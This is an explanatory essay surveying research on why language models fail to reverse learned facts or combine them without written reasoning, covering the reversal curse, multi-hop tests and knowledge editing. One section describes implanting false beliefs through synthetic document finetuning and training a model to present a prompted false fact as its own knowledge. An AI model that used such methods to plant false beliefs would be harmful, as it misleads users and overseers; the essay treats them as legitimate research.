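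The failure extends beyond sentences of the form "A is B". In another experiment, Llama models learned instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both forms give the same instruction, so the model doesn't have to infer a converse. Training also included 1,000 examples of questions with the prescribed answers. On new questions, the models gave the prescribed answer more than 80 per cent of the time if the instruction had put the question first, but less than 7 per cent of the time if it had put the answer first.

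Berglund and colleagues hesitate to call this a failure of deduction, because a language model learns to predict what people would write and might infer the reverse without producing it. They prefer to say that the models miss a pattern in their training text. Texts that contain "A is B" are more likely than others to contain "B is A", and a good learner would use this pattern.

### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

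Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named 79 per cent of the parents, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it couldn't name her son. It named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 33 per cent of the pairs, and a single attempt succeeded 28 per cent of the time.

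The usually quoted figures of 79 and 33 per cent are calculated from different sets of pairs. The 33 per cent covers only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so it should be compared with 100 per cent rather than 79.

Even so, this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because we don't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Writers usually mention a film star's mother when writing about the star, so the other order is presumably rare, but the data may include it for some pairs. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training show the same gap, which counts against that explanation.

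We can't use Tom Cruise's mother to test newer models, because the paper contains both the question of who her son is and the answer. Large training sets also state many common facts repeatedly and in different orders, which can hide the failure, so it should show up mostly with facts that people rarely write down.

### Picking the answer from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities. They asked open questions and also multiple-choice questions with four options. Their results for LLaMA3-8B show the pattern:

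| Order in training | Question | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| name first | name given, find description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| name first | description given, find name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| description first | description given, find name | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| description first | name given, find description | 4.9% | 28.1% |

(The scores for open answers measure how many of the correct answer's words the model produced. With four options, guessing would score 25 per cent.)

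In the second row, the model almost never produces the name but usually picks it out of four options. The third row is stranger because the model can name the person when asked directly, yet it does little better than guessing when the right name is one of the options.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models began with a name at least 70 per cent of the time, even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only among the options. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. When it had to match the description to a name, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

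Lin and colleagues conclude that the models can understand that A and B are equivalent but have trouble recalling A from B. But the models could do well in the second row without any link from the description to the name. They could take each of the four names, recall its description in the order they had learned, and compare it with the question. Sidman's monkeys could have used the same strategy with the two lines, but apparently didn't. The strategy fails when the description came first in training, because the models then can't recall the description from the name.

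Co-occurrence doesn't explain the results, because both kinds of training put each name beside its description equally often. A model that just picked the option it had seen near the description would do equally well after either kind. Lin and colleagues also tried to train away the models' tendency to start from names, with little success.

### Why one direction leaves the other untouched

GPT and Llama models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right. Training such a model on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the probability of "Bob" after "Alice's husband is", but the training signal doesn't include the probability of "Alice" after words about Bob.

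A small example shows what this does to the weights. Suppose there are only four names, and a table holds a score for each name as the next word after each other name. To turn the scores in a row into probabilities, we raise e to the power of each score and divide by the row's total. All scores start at zero, so after "Alice" every name has a probability of 25 per cent. We now take one training step on the sequence "Alice, Bob", with a step size of 1:

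| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scores after "Alice" | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| scores after "Bob" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Bob" after "Alice" rises to about 48 per cent, and further steps take it towards 100. The probability of "Alice" after "Bob" stays at 25 per cent however long we train, because these steps never change Bob's row.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), Hanlin Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their training set contains many pairs in both orders, which is evidence that the two relations are inverses, and other pairs in only one order. For the pairs in only one order, the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reversed answer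 never exceeds 1/M, the chance of picking it at random from the M tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary.

The proof simplifies the problem compared with real text. Each person is one token, and in a tested pair, B appears only as an answer, never at the start of a sentence, so training doesn't change B's row. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 reversed pairs left out of training.

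One could change the training signal so that it raises the probability of A after B whenever it raises the probability of B after A. But Hanlin Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

### A bridge from Alice to Alice

In Hanlin Zhu's proof, the model has to learn that one relation is the inverse of another. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show that a model can fail to reverse a relation even when the inverse is built in. Their one-layer model represents each relation as a list of numbers, and the list for "wife" is the list for "husband" with every sign flipped. They prove that after training only on sentences about husbands, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other wife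 when asked who Bob's wife is.

They also prove that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" makes the margin positive, even though these sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. This happens because gradient descent, the usual training method, tends in models like this towards the table of weights with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm measures the size of a table, and for tables with similar entries it is smaller when their rows resemble each other.

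Suppose a table with two rows and two columns must have a 1 in the entry from Alice to Bob, and the other entries are free. The table with the smallest nuclear norm has 0 everywhere else, including from Bob to Alice. Now suppose the entries from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob must also be 1. If the entry from Bob to Alice is 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. If it is 1, both rows are the same and the norm is 2, the lowest possible. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore fills in the reverse relation when the other three entries must be 1.

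In practice the method needs different training questions. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples with the plain sentences about names, the model never learned to reverse the relation. Its accuracy on the reversed relation reached about 50 per cent when the training questions were "The name of Alice's husband is?" (answer: Bob, repeated six times), "The wife of Alice's husband is?" (answer: Alice) and "The name of Bob is?" (answer: Bob). Training on the husbands alone gave an accuracy of about zero.

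Ma and colleagues describe this as breaking the curse without training on reversed data. That is literally true, since no training question has the form "Who is Bob's wife?" But the model is trained to produce "Alice" as the wife of someone it has learned to call Bob, which is much closer to the reversed fact than "The name of Alice is Alice" is.

The model could also answer that question correctly by copying the name in it. It partly learned to do this, and sometimes answered that Bob's wife is Bob. Longer names also made reversal harder. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only about 10 per cent when the names were three tokens long.

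### Word order or the inverse relation?

A model that can't say who Bob's wife is may not understand how "wife" relates to "husband", or it may fail because of word order. Yihua Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the other Zhu's, separated these two explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained models built like GPT-2 from scratch on text about invented people. The text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A" for some families, but only the first for the test families.

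For a test family, the model has read only that A is the father of B. Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the answer, B, comes after A, as it did in training. Answering "Who is the father of B?" requires no inference, but the answer, A, comes before B in the training sentence. If the models lacked the inverse relation, they should fail the first question and pass the second.

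Under the best training conditions, the models correctly answered over 95 per cent of questions asked in the direction they had learned, but they did far worse on reversed questions. The same gap appeared for relations that hold both ways, such as "friend". Reversing "friend" doesn't require a model to connect two different words, so a failure to link a word to its inverse can't explain the gap there.

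This is good evidence against the idea that models fail because they don't know what the relation words mean. However, with 2,000 training families, the models almost always failed when the prompt introduced two new people and stated the relation between them, even though they could say who A's son was in test families that had appeared in their training text. With more training families, they became good at handling new people but worse at answering about the test families, probably because they had too many names to store. This decline was smaller in deeper models.

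In Yihua Zhu and colleagues' models, the order effect also appeared when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3 had handled that case almost perfectly, so their models differ from GPT-3 in more than size. The researchers tested one pretrained model, GPT-2 small, with new people in the prompt, but didn't compare its answers to forward and reversed questions. Most of their results come from a single training run.

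### Practice in both directions

The obvious remedy is to train on the reversed sentences too. In Yihua Zhu's data, facts about jobs appeared both as "chef is the job of A" and as "A's job is chef", and the models answered questions about equally well in either order. But a model trained on "B is A" doesn't need to infer it from "A is B". Rewriting training text on a large scale also takes work and may distort the statistics of the language.

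Another remedy is to change what the model has to predict. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-word training with two kinds of masked training, which hides some words for the model to fill in. One kind used BERT-Large, a masked language model that can use the words on both sides of a gap. The other used Gemma-3 4B, an autoregressive model from 2025. For Gemma, each training text contained the sentence twice, first with words hidden and then complete, and the model learned to predict the complete copy.

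Training showed some facts in both directions: all but 200 of 20,000 in the artificial language, 40 per cent of those with nonsense words and about half of those about invented celebrities. The test facts had appeared only from A to B. Coda-Forno and colleagues call A the source:

| Test | Masked language model | Autoregressive model with masked training | Either, if the source is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
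| artificial language | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(For the artificial language, they trained small models from scratch instead of using BERT and Gemma.)

Models trained in the ordinary way, including Gemma, scored near zero on reversal, so the failure didn't end with GPT-3's generation, at least in a model of 4 billion parameters. The difference between 86.4 and 45.0 per cent is weak evidence of which kind of masking is better, because BERT and Gemma differ in many other ways.

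In the last column, training hid other words but never the source, A, so the models never had to predict A from B, and they couldn't reverse any of the test facts. Masking therefore helps because it gives practice in predicting A from B. General practice at filling gaps isn't enough, and neither is access to the text on both sides of a gap. In the artificial language, the autoregressive model needed little more than training that hid the source some of the time, while the masked language model succeeded reliably only if training hid both the source and the target, B.

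### One stored fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether a model that can answer in both directions stores one fact or two. They recorded the model's internal states when it predicted B from A and when it predicted A from B. They expected a single stored fact to produce two states that were closer together than the states for unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the two states were far apart.

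Two states can be far apart and still be related in a regular way, so the researchers subtracted the second state from the first for each fact. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell these differences from differences between two separate facts. Success would have shown that reversal changes the state in a recognizable way. The probe couldn't tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts in Gemma, and in BERT it mostly couldn't tell them from pairs of facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with a separate entry for each direction.

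The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe can't rule out a more complicated mapping from a fact to its reverse. The distances have a weakness too, because a network about to produce "Alice" should be in a different state from one about to produce "Bob", even if both answers come from the same stored fact. The two measures also seem to conflict on which model groups facts by their source. The distances suggest it is Gemma, while the researchers take the probe results to suggest it is BERT.

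I think the masking results are better evidence than the probes. They show that training a model to get from A to B doesn't by itself create anything the model can use to get from B to A. They don't show whether training in both directions creates two entries or one that works both ways.

### Filling gaps in any order

Masked diffusion models generate text by starting with a sequence of gaps and filling them in step by step, in any order. They reverse facts much better than comparable autoregressive models. In Yihua Zhu's experiments, a diffusion model scored about 4 per cent higher on reversed questions than on forward ones, but this kind of model was hard to train on her data, so she and her colleagues draw only a qualitative conclusion.

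Random gaps in the training text make masked diffusion models predict A from B, but this usual explanation for why they do better on reversed questions is incomplete, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Training on "A is B" can produce "[gap] is B", where the model has to find A to the left of B. The reversed question is "B is [gap]", where A is on the right. It isn't obvious why learning to fill the first gap should help with the second.

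Jeon and colleagues answer this for a model with one layer, where B's contribution to the score for A is the product of two numbers. One measures how strongly B supports A and is the same wherever the two words stand. The other, the attention weight, measures how much the gap draws on B and depends on position. Training on the first gap increases B's support for A, which the model also uses to fill the second gap. The model still has to give B enough attention in the new position. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two positions tend to rise and fall together.

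One of these assumptions is a statistical idealisation, and they don't claim that it holds in practical models. They report that trained one-layer models and two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, behave consistently with the theory.

This account is compatible with Coda-Forno's two entries, though it may sound like the opposite. In Jeon's model, the same entry helps to find A from B whether A is on the left or the right, and a different entry is used to find B from A. Training on sentences with random gaps strengthens both entries, because sometimes A is missing and sometimes B. Autoregressive training on "A is B" covers only the step from A to B.

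### People and their names

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the failure to reverse relations starts with names. They first gave each person and each relation its own single learnable representation, with no name attached. Ordinary transformers then learned to reverse relations they had seen in only one direction, without masking or reversed copies of the test facts. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first and 0.5 would result if it always came second.

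Even a model with one layer did well. This seems to conflict with Hanlin Zhu's theorem, but the theorem assumes that the people in a tested pair appear in only one fact. In Wang and Sun's data, each person takes part in six kinds of relation, so people generally appear both at the start of facts and as answers. Training on these additional facts probably helps the model in a way the theorem doesn't account for.

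Then Wang and Sun gave each person a first and a last name, each shared with nine other people. The same kind of model now got none of the reversed questions right. Wang and Sun suggest two causes. A model may represent a person differently when it reads her name than when it is about to produce it, so what it learns about her in one role doesn't carry over to the other. Similar names may also activate overlapping parts of the network, so a training step that changes what the model stores about one person also changes what it stores about people with similar names, in proportion to the overlap.

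Wang and Sun tested a repair for each cause. They first trained models to predict an internal representation of the person instead of the words of her name, using a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture. Shallow models learned to reverse the relation quite well, but performance fell with more layers or more people sharing each name. With 20 people per name, it could drop almost to zero in deeper models. Adding a memory layer, which in effect gave each full name a separate place in the network, greatly improved the results. The memory layer alone had no effect, which supports the idea that both causes matter.

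The ability to reverse is useful for more than names. Suppose a model learns in training that X is 5, Y is 3, and X plus Y equals Z. To store the value of Z, it has to reverse "X plus Y equals Z" into "Z equals 8". Wang and Sun's modified models solved large puzzles of this kind using facts stored in their weights. They did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts and could write out their reasoning. However, Wang and Sun had built their models for the task, while the other two were general models.

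Wang and Sun don't claim to have solved the underlying problem. They had to specify in advance where the network would represent a person. The memory layer also relies on each person having exactly one name, so it would hinder a model that had to learn that two names belong to the same person.

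## Which other consequences of learned facts do language models fail to draw?

Besides failing to reverse facts they have learned, language models fail to combine facts that they learned separately. These failures to combine facts become more common as the chain of facts gets longer, but most of them disappear when the model can write out its steps. A model can also accept a new fact without changing its answers about related matters. These different kinds of failure don't all have the same remedy.

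### Combining two facts silently

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" has two hops, because answering it requires two facts in succession. John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. To answer by latent inference, a model has to name Ono immediately, without first writing Lennon's name.

A model can answer correctly without combining facts, since it may have read about "Imagine" and Yoko Ono in the same article. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text.

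In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts in a pair never appeared in the same document. For 450 pairs, the training data also included examples of the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

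The models had learned the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two models the researchers could check, the right answer was hardly more probable than an answer taken from another question.

One possible reason is that a transformer processes text through its layers in a fixed order. If a model retrieves the name of Russ's spouse, Hay, only in layer 20, it can't then use Hay's birthplace stored in layer 10. But if that were the whole problem, about half the pairs would be stored in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and the model still failed. They trained another model to represent the spouse internally while reading the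 combined question, but it failed too because this didn't carry over to the test couples.

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, though this may not be inference. A model trained on "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" together can learn to link Russ directly to Showing. Models without fine-tuning also sometimes combined the facts when both were in the prompt, among facts about ten other couples.

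In a further experiment, only one of the two facts behind each question was invented. Llama learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to say who created her favourite language. It recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, but answered only roughly 20 per cent of the combined questions. That is about a third of what it would have scored if it had always combined the facts it knew. No training text mentioned both Nadia and the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the facts when it answered correctly.

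### A fact the model has only met on its own

It is odd that a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. An experiment with small models suggests why. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a transformer with eight layers from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 2,000 of the facts out of all the two-hop questions, so the model met these facts only on their own. It then had to answer new two-hop questions:

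| Fact needed first | Fact needed second | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| met in combinations | met in combinations | 100% | 100% |
| met only alone | met in combinations | improves late in training | 97% |
| met in combinations | met only alone | near chance | 97% |
| met only alone | met only alone | near chance | 84% |

In the Russ and Hay example, the lower layers of the ordinary model correctly identify Hay as Russ's spouse. The upper layers then have to find Hay's birthplace, which they have never learned to do. When the model was trained on the birthplace alone, its lower layers already produced "Showing", and the upper layers only had to pass it on.

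The looped model runs the text through the same four layers twice. On the second pass, the layers that can find Hay's birthplace receive something close to the name "Hay" as input, so they can use what they learned from the simple fact.

This could also explain the result with Nadia and Scala. People probably mention the creator of Scala in many contexts, so Llama may have learned that fact in a form its upper layers can use, whereas Hay's birthplace came up in training only in questions about Hay. We can't confirm this without knowing what was in Llama's training text. But in the small models, a fact can be available when a question names Hay and unavailable when the model has to identify Hay through Russ. Elga and Rayo would put these two cases in separate rows of an access table.

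### How many steps can recent models take?

Newer models are better at combining facts from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, without letting them write out their reasoning ("no-CoT" means no chain of thought). He chose questions where guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

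| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance with four hops. Greenblatt could only suppress Gemini's written reasoning, not turn it off, and he thinks there is slightly less than a 10 per cent probability that this greatly inflated its scores.

The drop from two hops to three is about what we would expect if a model had the same chance of success at each link. If Gemini links two facts successfully 60 per cent of the time, it should make two links in a row 36 per cent of the time, and it scored 34. The same calculation predicts about 10 per cent for Opus 4, which scored 7. But it also predicts 22 per cent for Gemini with four hops, which is well above chance. So Gemini seems to reach a limit, as well as risking an error at each link. (This is a rough check, because the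 kinds of question also changed with the number of hops.)

Language models find it easier to recall several separate facts than to recall one fact and use it to look up another. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two remembered numbers, such as someone's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, 85.7 per cent of the time. It could name the element whose atomic number was the sum 7.3 per cent of the time. It rarely gets a single fact of this kind wrong, so the difficulty is in using the sum to look up something else.

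Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, shows the effect of length more directly. The test compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Each question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to Belgrade's airport. The versions differed only in how they identified Belgrade:

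| How the question identified Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| by name | 100% | 30% |
| as the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds one reasoning step. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the difference between 70 and 62 per cent could be chance, but the fall from 100 to 20 per cent is too large to be chance. Subramani estimates from 24 prompts that Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three, but does not claim that the test was systematic.

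Astra's design may partly explain the improvement. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) says that, according to The Information, Astra uses recurrent depth, the kind of looping in Zhang's experiment. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the extent of the looping. Subramani suspects that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. But this is one comparison between two models that may differ in many ways, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence.

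### What writing adds

When Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, it answered 96.8 per cent of Greenblatt's questions correctly, and more than 95 per cent at every number of hops. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered only 31 per cent of two-hop questions correctly. So by writing out its reasoning, Opus 4.5 can draw nearly all the consequences that it misses when it answers immediately.

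Writing does more than give a model extra time. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini in Greenblatt's table already include some extra time, because he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information, but they let the model compute more before it answers. Without them, Opus 4 scored 17 per cent instead of 31 on two-hop questions, and Gemini scored 46 instead of 60.

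These gains are large but fall well short of what writing achieves for Opus 4.5. A written word can carry a result from the model's last layer back to its first, which filler can't do. Once a model has written "Hay", it can look up Hay's birthplace just as it would if the user had asked about Hay.

Written reasoning helps with more than trivia questions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, measuring a question's difficulty by how long it takes a person. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take a person three minutes. This length had doubled about once a year since 2019, though the doubling time could be anywhere from under six months to almost two years. With written reasoning, the length of software tasks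 that models can do has doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues think most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

Astra has exceeded the slower trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks, though the estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything in the test right. The earlier forecast was about seven minutes by 2028, so we should be careful about treating any particular number of unwritten reasoning steps as a fixed limit of language models.

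### When somebody changes a fact

A model that learns a new fact may also have to revise old ones. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). If we edit a model to add the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, its outputs should also identify Jack as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. They tested 5,000 edits and found that the leading methods for altering a model's weights didn't consistently update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores.

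It isn't always clear what follows from a false fact. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might be a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Logic rules out some combinations of beliefs, but it doesn't determine which old beliefs to give up, as Harman argued in the case of people.

In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues deal with this by writing several paragraphs about a world where the false fact is true, including some of its implications. They have a language model write documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They call this synthetic document finetuning. They compare it with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights directly. Their experiments mostly use Llama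 3.3 70B and 24 false facts.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To see whether a model would use it, the researchers asked the model for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, among other things. Both the prompt and the synthetic documents usually led the model to answer as if the false fact were true, but AlphaEdit didn't. A model with the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

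The researchers then challenged the models, for example by telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to reason from first principles. Belief fell sharply in the models that had only a prompt, and slightly in those trained on documents. The trained models also kept their beliefs in debates with another model, except on some of the most implausible facts. Internally, they represented most of the implanted facts much as they represented true ones.

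So fine-tuning can lead a model to consequences several steps away, which seems to conflict with the results about Russ and Hay. The results probably differ because the documents can state some of the consequences and because the models could reason as they wrote full answers. The experiments therefore don't show that a model trained on only the fact itself can draw its consequences without writing out its reasoning.

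Even the trained models were inconsistent. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. Such a model seems fragmented, in that its answer depends on whether it is solving a problem or criticising a text.

A fact in the prompt has many of the right effects on a model's answers, but the model gives it up easily. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the strengths of prompting with those of training on documents. They trained one model on documents about false facts, each starting with its fact in a special tag, then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the rate at which the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9 per cent before this training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86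 per cent after 10,000.

The figure of 9 per cent understates how often the original model used the fact. When it did, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt, which counted as a failure. The training mainly changed whether the model presented the fact as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger also found that words such as "false" and "wrong" became much less prominent in the model's internal states after the training. But the trained model still abandoned the new fact under pressure more often than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

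### Training on the consequences

If models miss the consequences of their training text, we could add the consequences to the text. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues use the model itself to do this:

1. Start with some sentences from a trusted source, or from the model.
2. Prompt the model to write further sentences that follow from these or contradict them.
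3. Get the model's probability that each sentence is true. Then find the most probable way to label the sentences true or false that respects the implications and contradictions.
4. Fine-tune the model on the sentences labelled true.

Suppose the model gives "Oslo is north of Rome" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome is south of Oslo" only 0.4. If we labelled each sentence separately, the first would be true and the second false, with a score of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, but those labels are inconsistent. Of the two consistent labellings, calling both sentences true scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and calling both false scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Both sentences therefore become training text, even though the model gave the second a probability below 0.5.

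When two credences are incoherent, this method favours the one the model is more confident about, a choice Joyce's accuracy argument left open. If the model is confident of something false, the method will train it on the consequences of that falsehood, which is a reason to start from a trusted source.

When the method started from trusted sentences, it improved accuracy by 3 to 26 per cent across three datasets, one of which tested reversals. When the model supplied the starting sentences itself, its accuracy at judging claims on one dataset rose by 12 per cent.

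No finite training text can make a model's beliefs closed under entailment, because the added sentences have consequences too. Somebody has to decide which consequences are worth adding, which raises Harman's problem of clutter again. Variety seems to matter more than repetition. *Believe It or Not* found that using varied documents, rather than paraphrases of the same description, was an important reason why the implanted facts affected answers on related subjects.

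A model may also store an added consequence as a separate fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models trained on a fact in both directions store a separate entry for each. If other consequences are stored the same way, they won't change when the original fact does. Suppose a model has learned both that Alice lives in Oslo and that she lives in Norway. If we then teach it that she has moved to Rome, it may still say that she lives in Norway. This would be another of Cohen's ripple effects, and we would have to correct the sentence about Norway separately because the extra training had added it.

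### Text the model can still read

Models drew consequences better from facts in the prompt than from facts in their weights in the cases of GPT-3's reversals, Russ and Hay, and Cohen's edits. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared the two directly in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), by giving models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The researchers used made-up words so that nothing from pretraining could help. One sentence was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another set of facts described an invented hierarchy of 110 categories.

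The models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly when the information was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning sometimes allowed reversals when the reversed facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also found that models generalised better from fine-tuning if the training data included inferences that a model had drawn with the text in its prompt, a method similar to that of Akyürek and colleagues.

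Lampinen and colleagues offer an explanation in *Latent Learning* (2025). Psychologists use this term for learning something that isn't useful at the time but may be later. In a classic experiment, rats explored a maze without any reward, and once food was added they quickly learned to run straight to it. Training a language model doesn't encourage this kind of learning, because a link from Bob back to Alice doesn't help predict the next word of "Alice's husband is Bob". If the sentence is in the prompt, all its words are still available when the question arrives, so the model can use them however the question requires.

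This suggests putting relevant training text back in the model's context. Lampinen and colleagues did so with an oracle, a retrieval system that always finds the relevant text, and the models generalised better on many of the tests. To learn to use the retrieved text, the models also needed training examples in which one part of a text helps with another.

A real retrieval system, however, has to find the text. An ordinary word search for "Bob" finds "Alice's husband is Bob" as easily as a search for "Alice" does. A two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, needs two searches. A search for "Russ" finds his marriage to Hay, but Hay's birthplace is in another document that doesn't mention Russ, so the system must then search for "Hay".

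Putting all the facts in the prompt avoids the search but may leave the model with the same problem. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a very small test, with 19 two-hop questions about 500 facts from pharmacology. With all 500 facts in the prompt, the model answered six questions correctly. When a retrieval system supplied the facts for each hop, the model answered 15 correctly and missed the other four because the system hadn't split the questions correctly. But Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could answer three-hop questions perfectly from tables in its prompt when he repeated the question and the tables, so how well a model can use the facts in a prompt depends on how they are presented.

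### More steps or the right cue

A model that can't immediately say where Russ's spouse was born needs to work it out in steps. The name "Russ" in the question is enough for the model to recall the spouse, Hay. Once it writes "Hay", it can recall the birthplace, Showing, because both steps use the facts in the direction the model learned them.

A model that has learned only that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer needs a cue to name her son. Nothing in the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" helps it recall Cruise, and it can write for a long time without getting any closer to the answer. It could list every celebrity it can recall, along with each one's mother, but that would be a long search. If the question offers Cruise as one of four possible answers, the model only has to recall the mothers of four people.

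Bjerring and Skipper's step counts therefore describe the failures with Russ and Hay fairly well if we count silent and written steps separately. But they don't fit reversals, which take only one step.

To answer some questions, a model needs both to write out its reasoning and to be given a cue. Suppose a model has learned in training that Alice's husband is Bob and that Alice was born in Bergen, and we ask where Bob's wife was born. Writing out its reasoning doesn't help by itself, because the model can't recall the wife's name from Bob's. If we mention Alice as one of several women who might be Bob's wife, the model can recall whom each of them married, pick Alice, and then recall that she was born in Bergen.

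## Is the reverse belief missing, or held but out of reach?

Suppose a language model has learned in training that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". If we ask who Daphne is, it mentions the film, but if we ask who directed the film, it gives a wrong name or none. It answers the second question easily when the training sentence is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues, who created Daphne as a fictional character, observed each of these behaviours in GPT-3.

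Whether the model believes that the film's director is Daphne depends on what belief requires:

| What counts as belief | Sentence only in training | Sentence also in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Broad implicit belief | yes | yes |
| Stored sentences | no, it has stored only the original | no, until it writes the converse |
| Accessible belief | yes for questions that mention Daphne, no for questions that mention only the film | yes for both |
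| Step-bounded belief | not yet, but after one step | not yet, but after one step |
| Interpretation of the whole pattern | unclear, because only some of its behaviour fits | yes |

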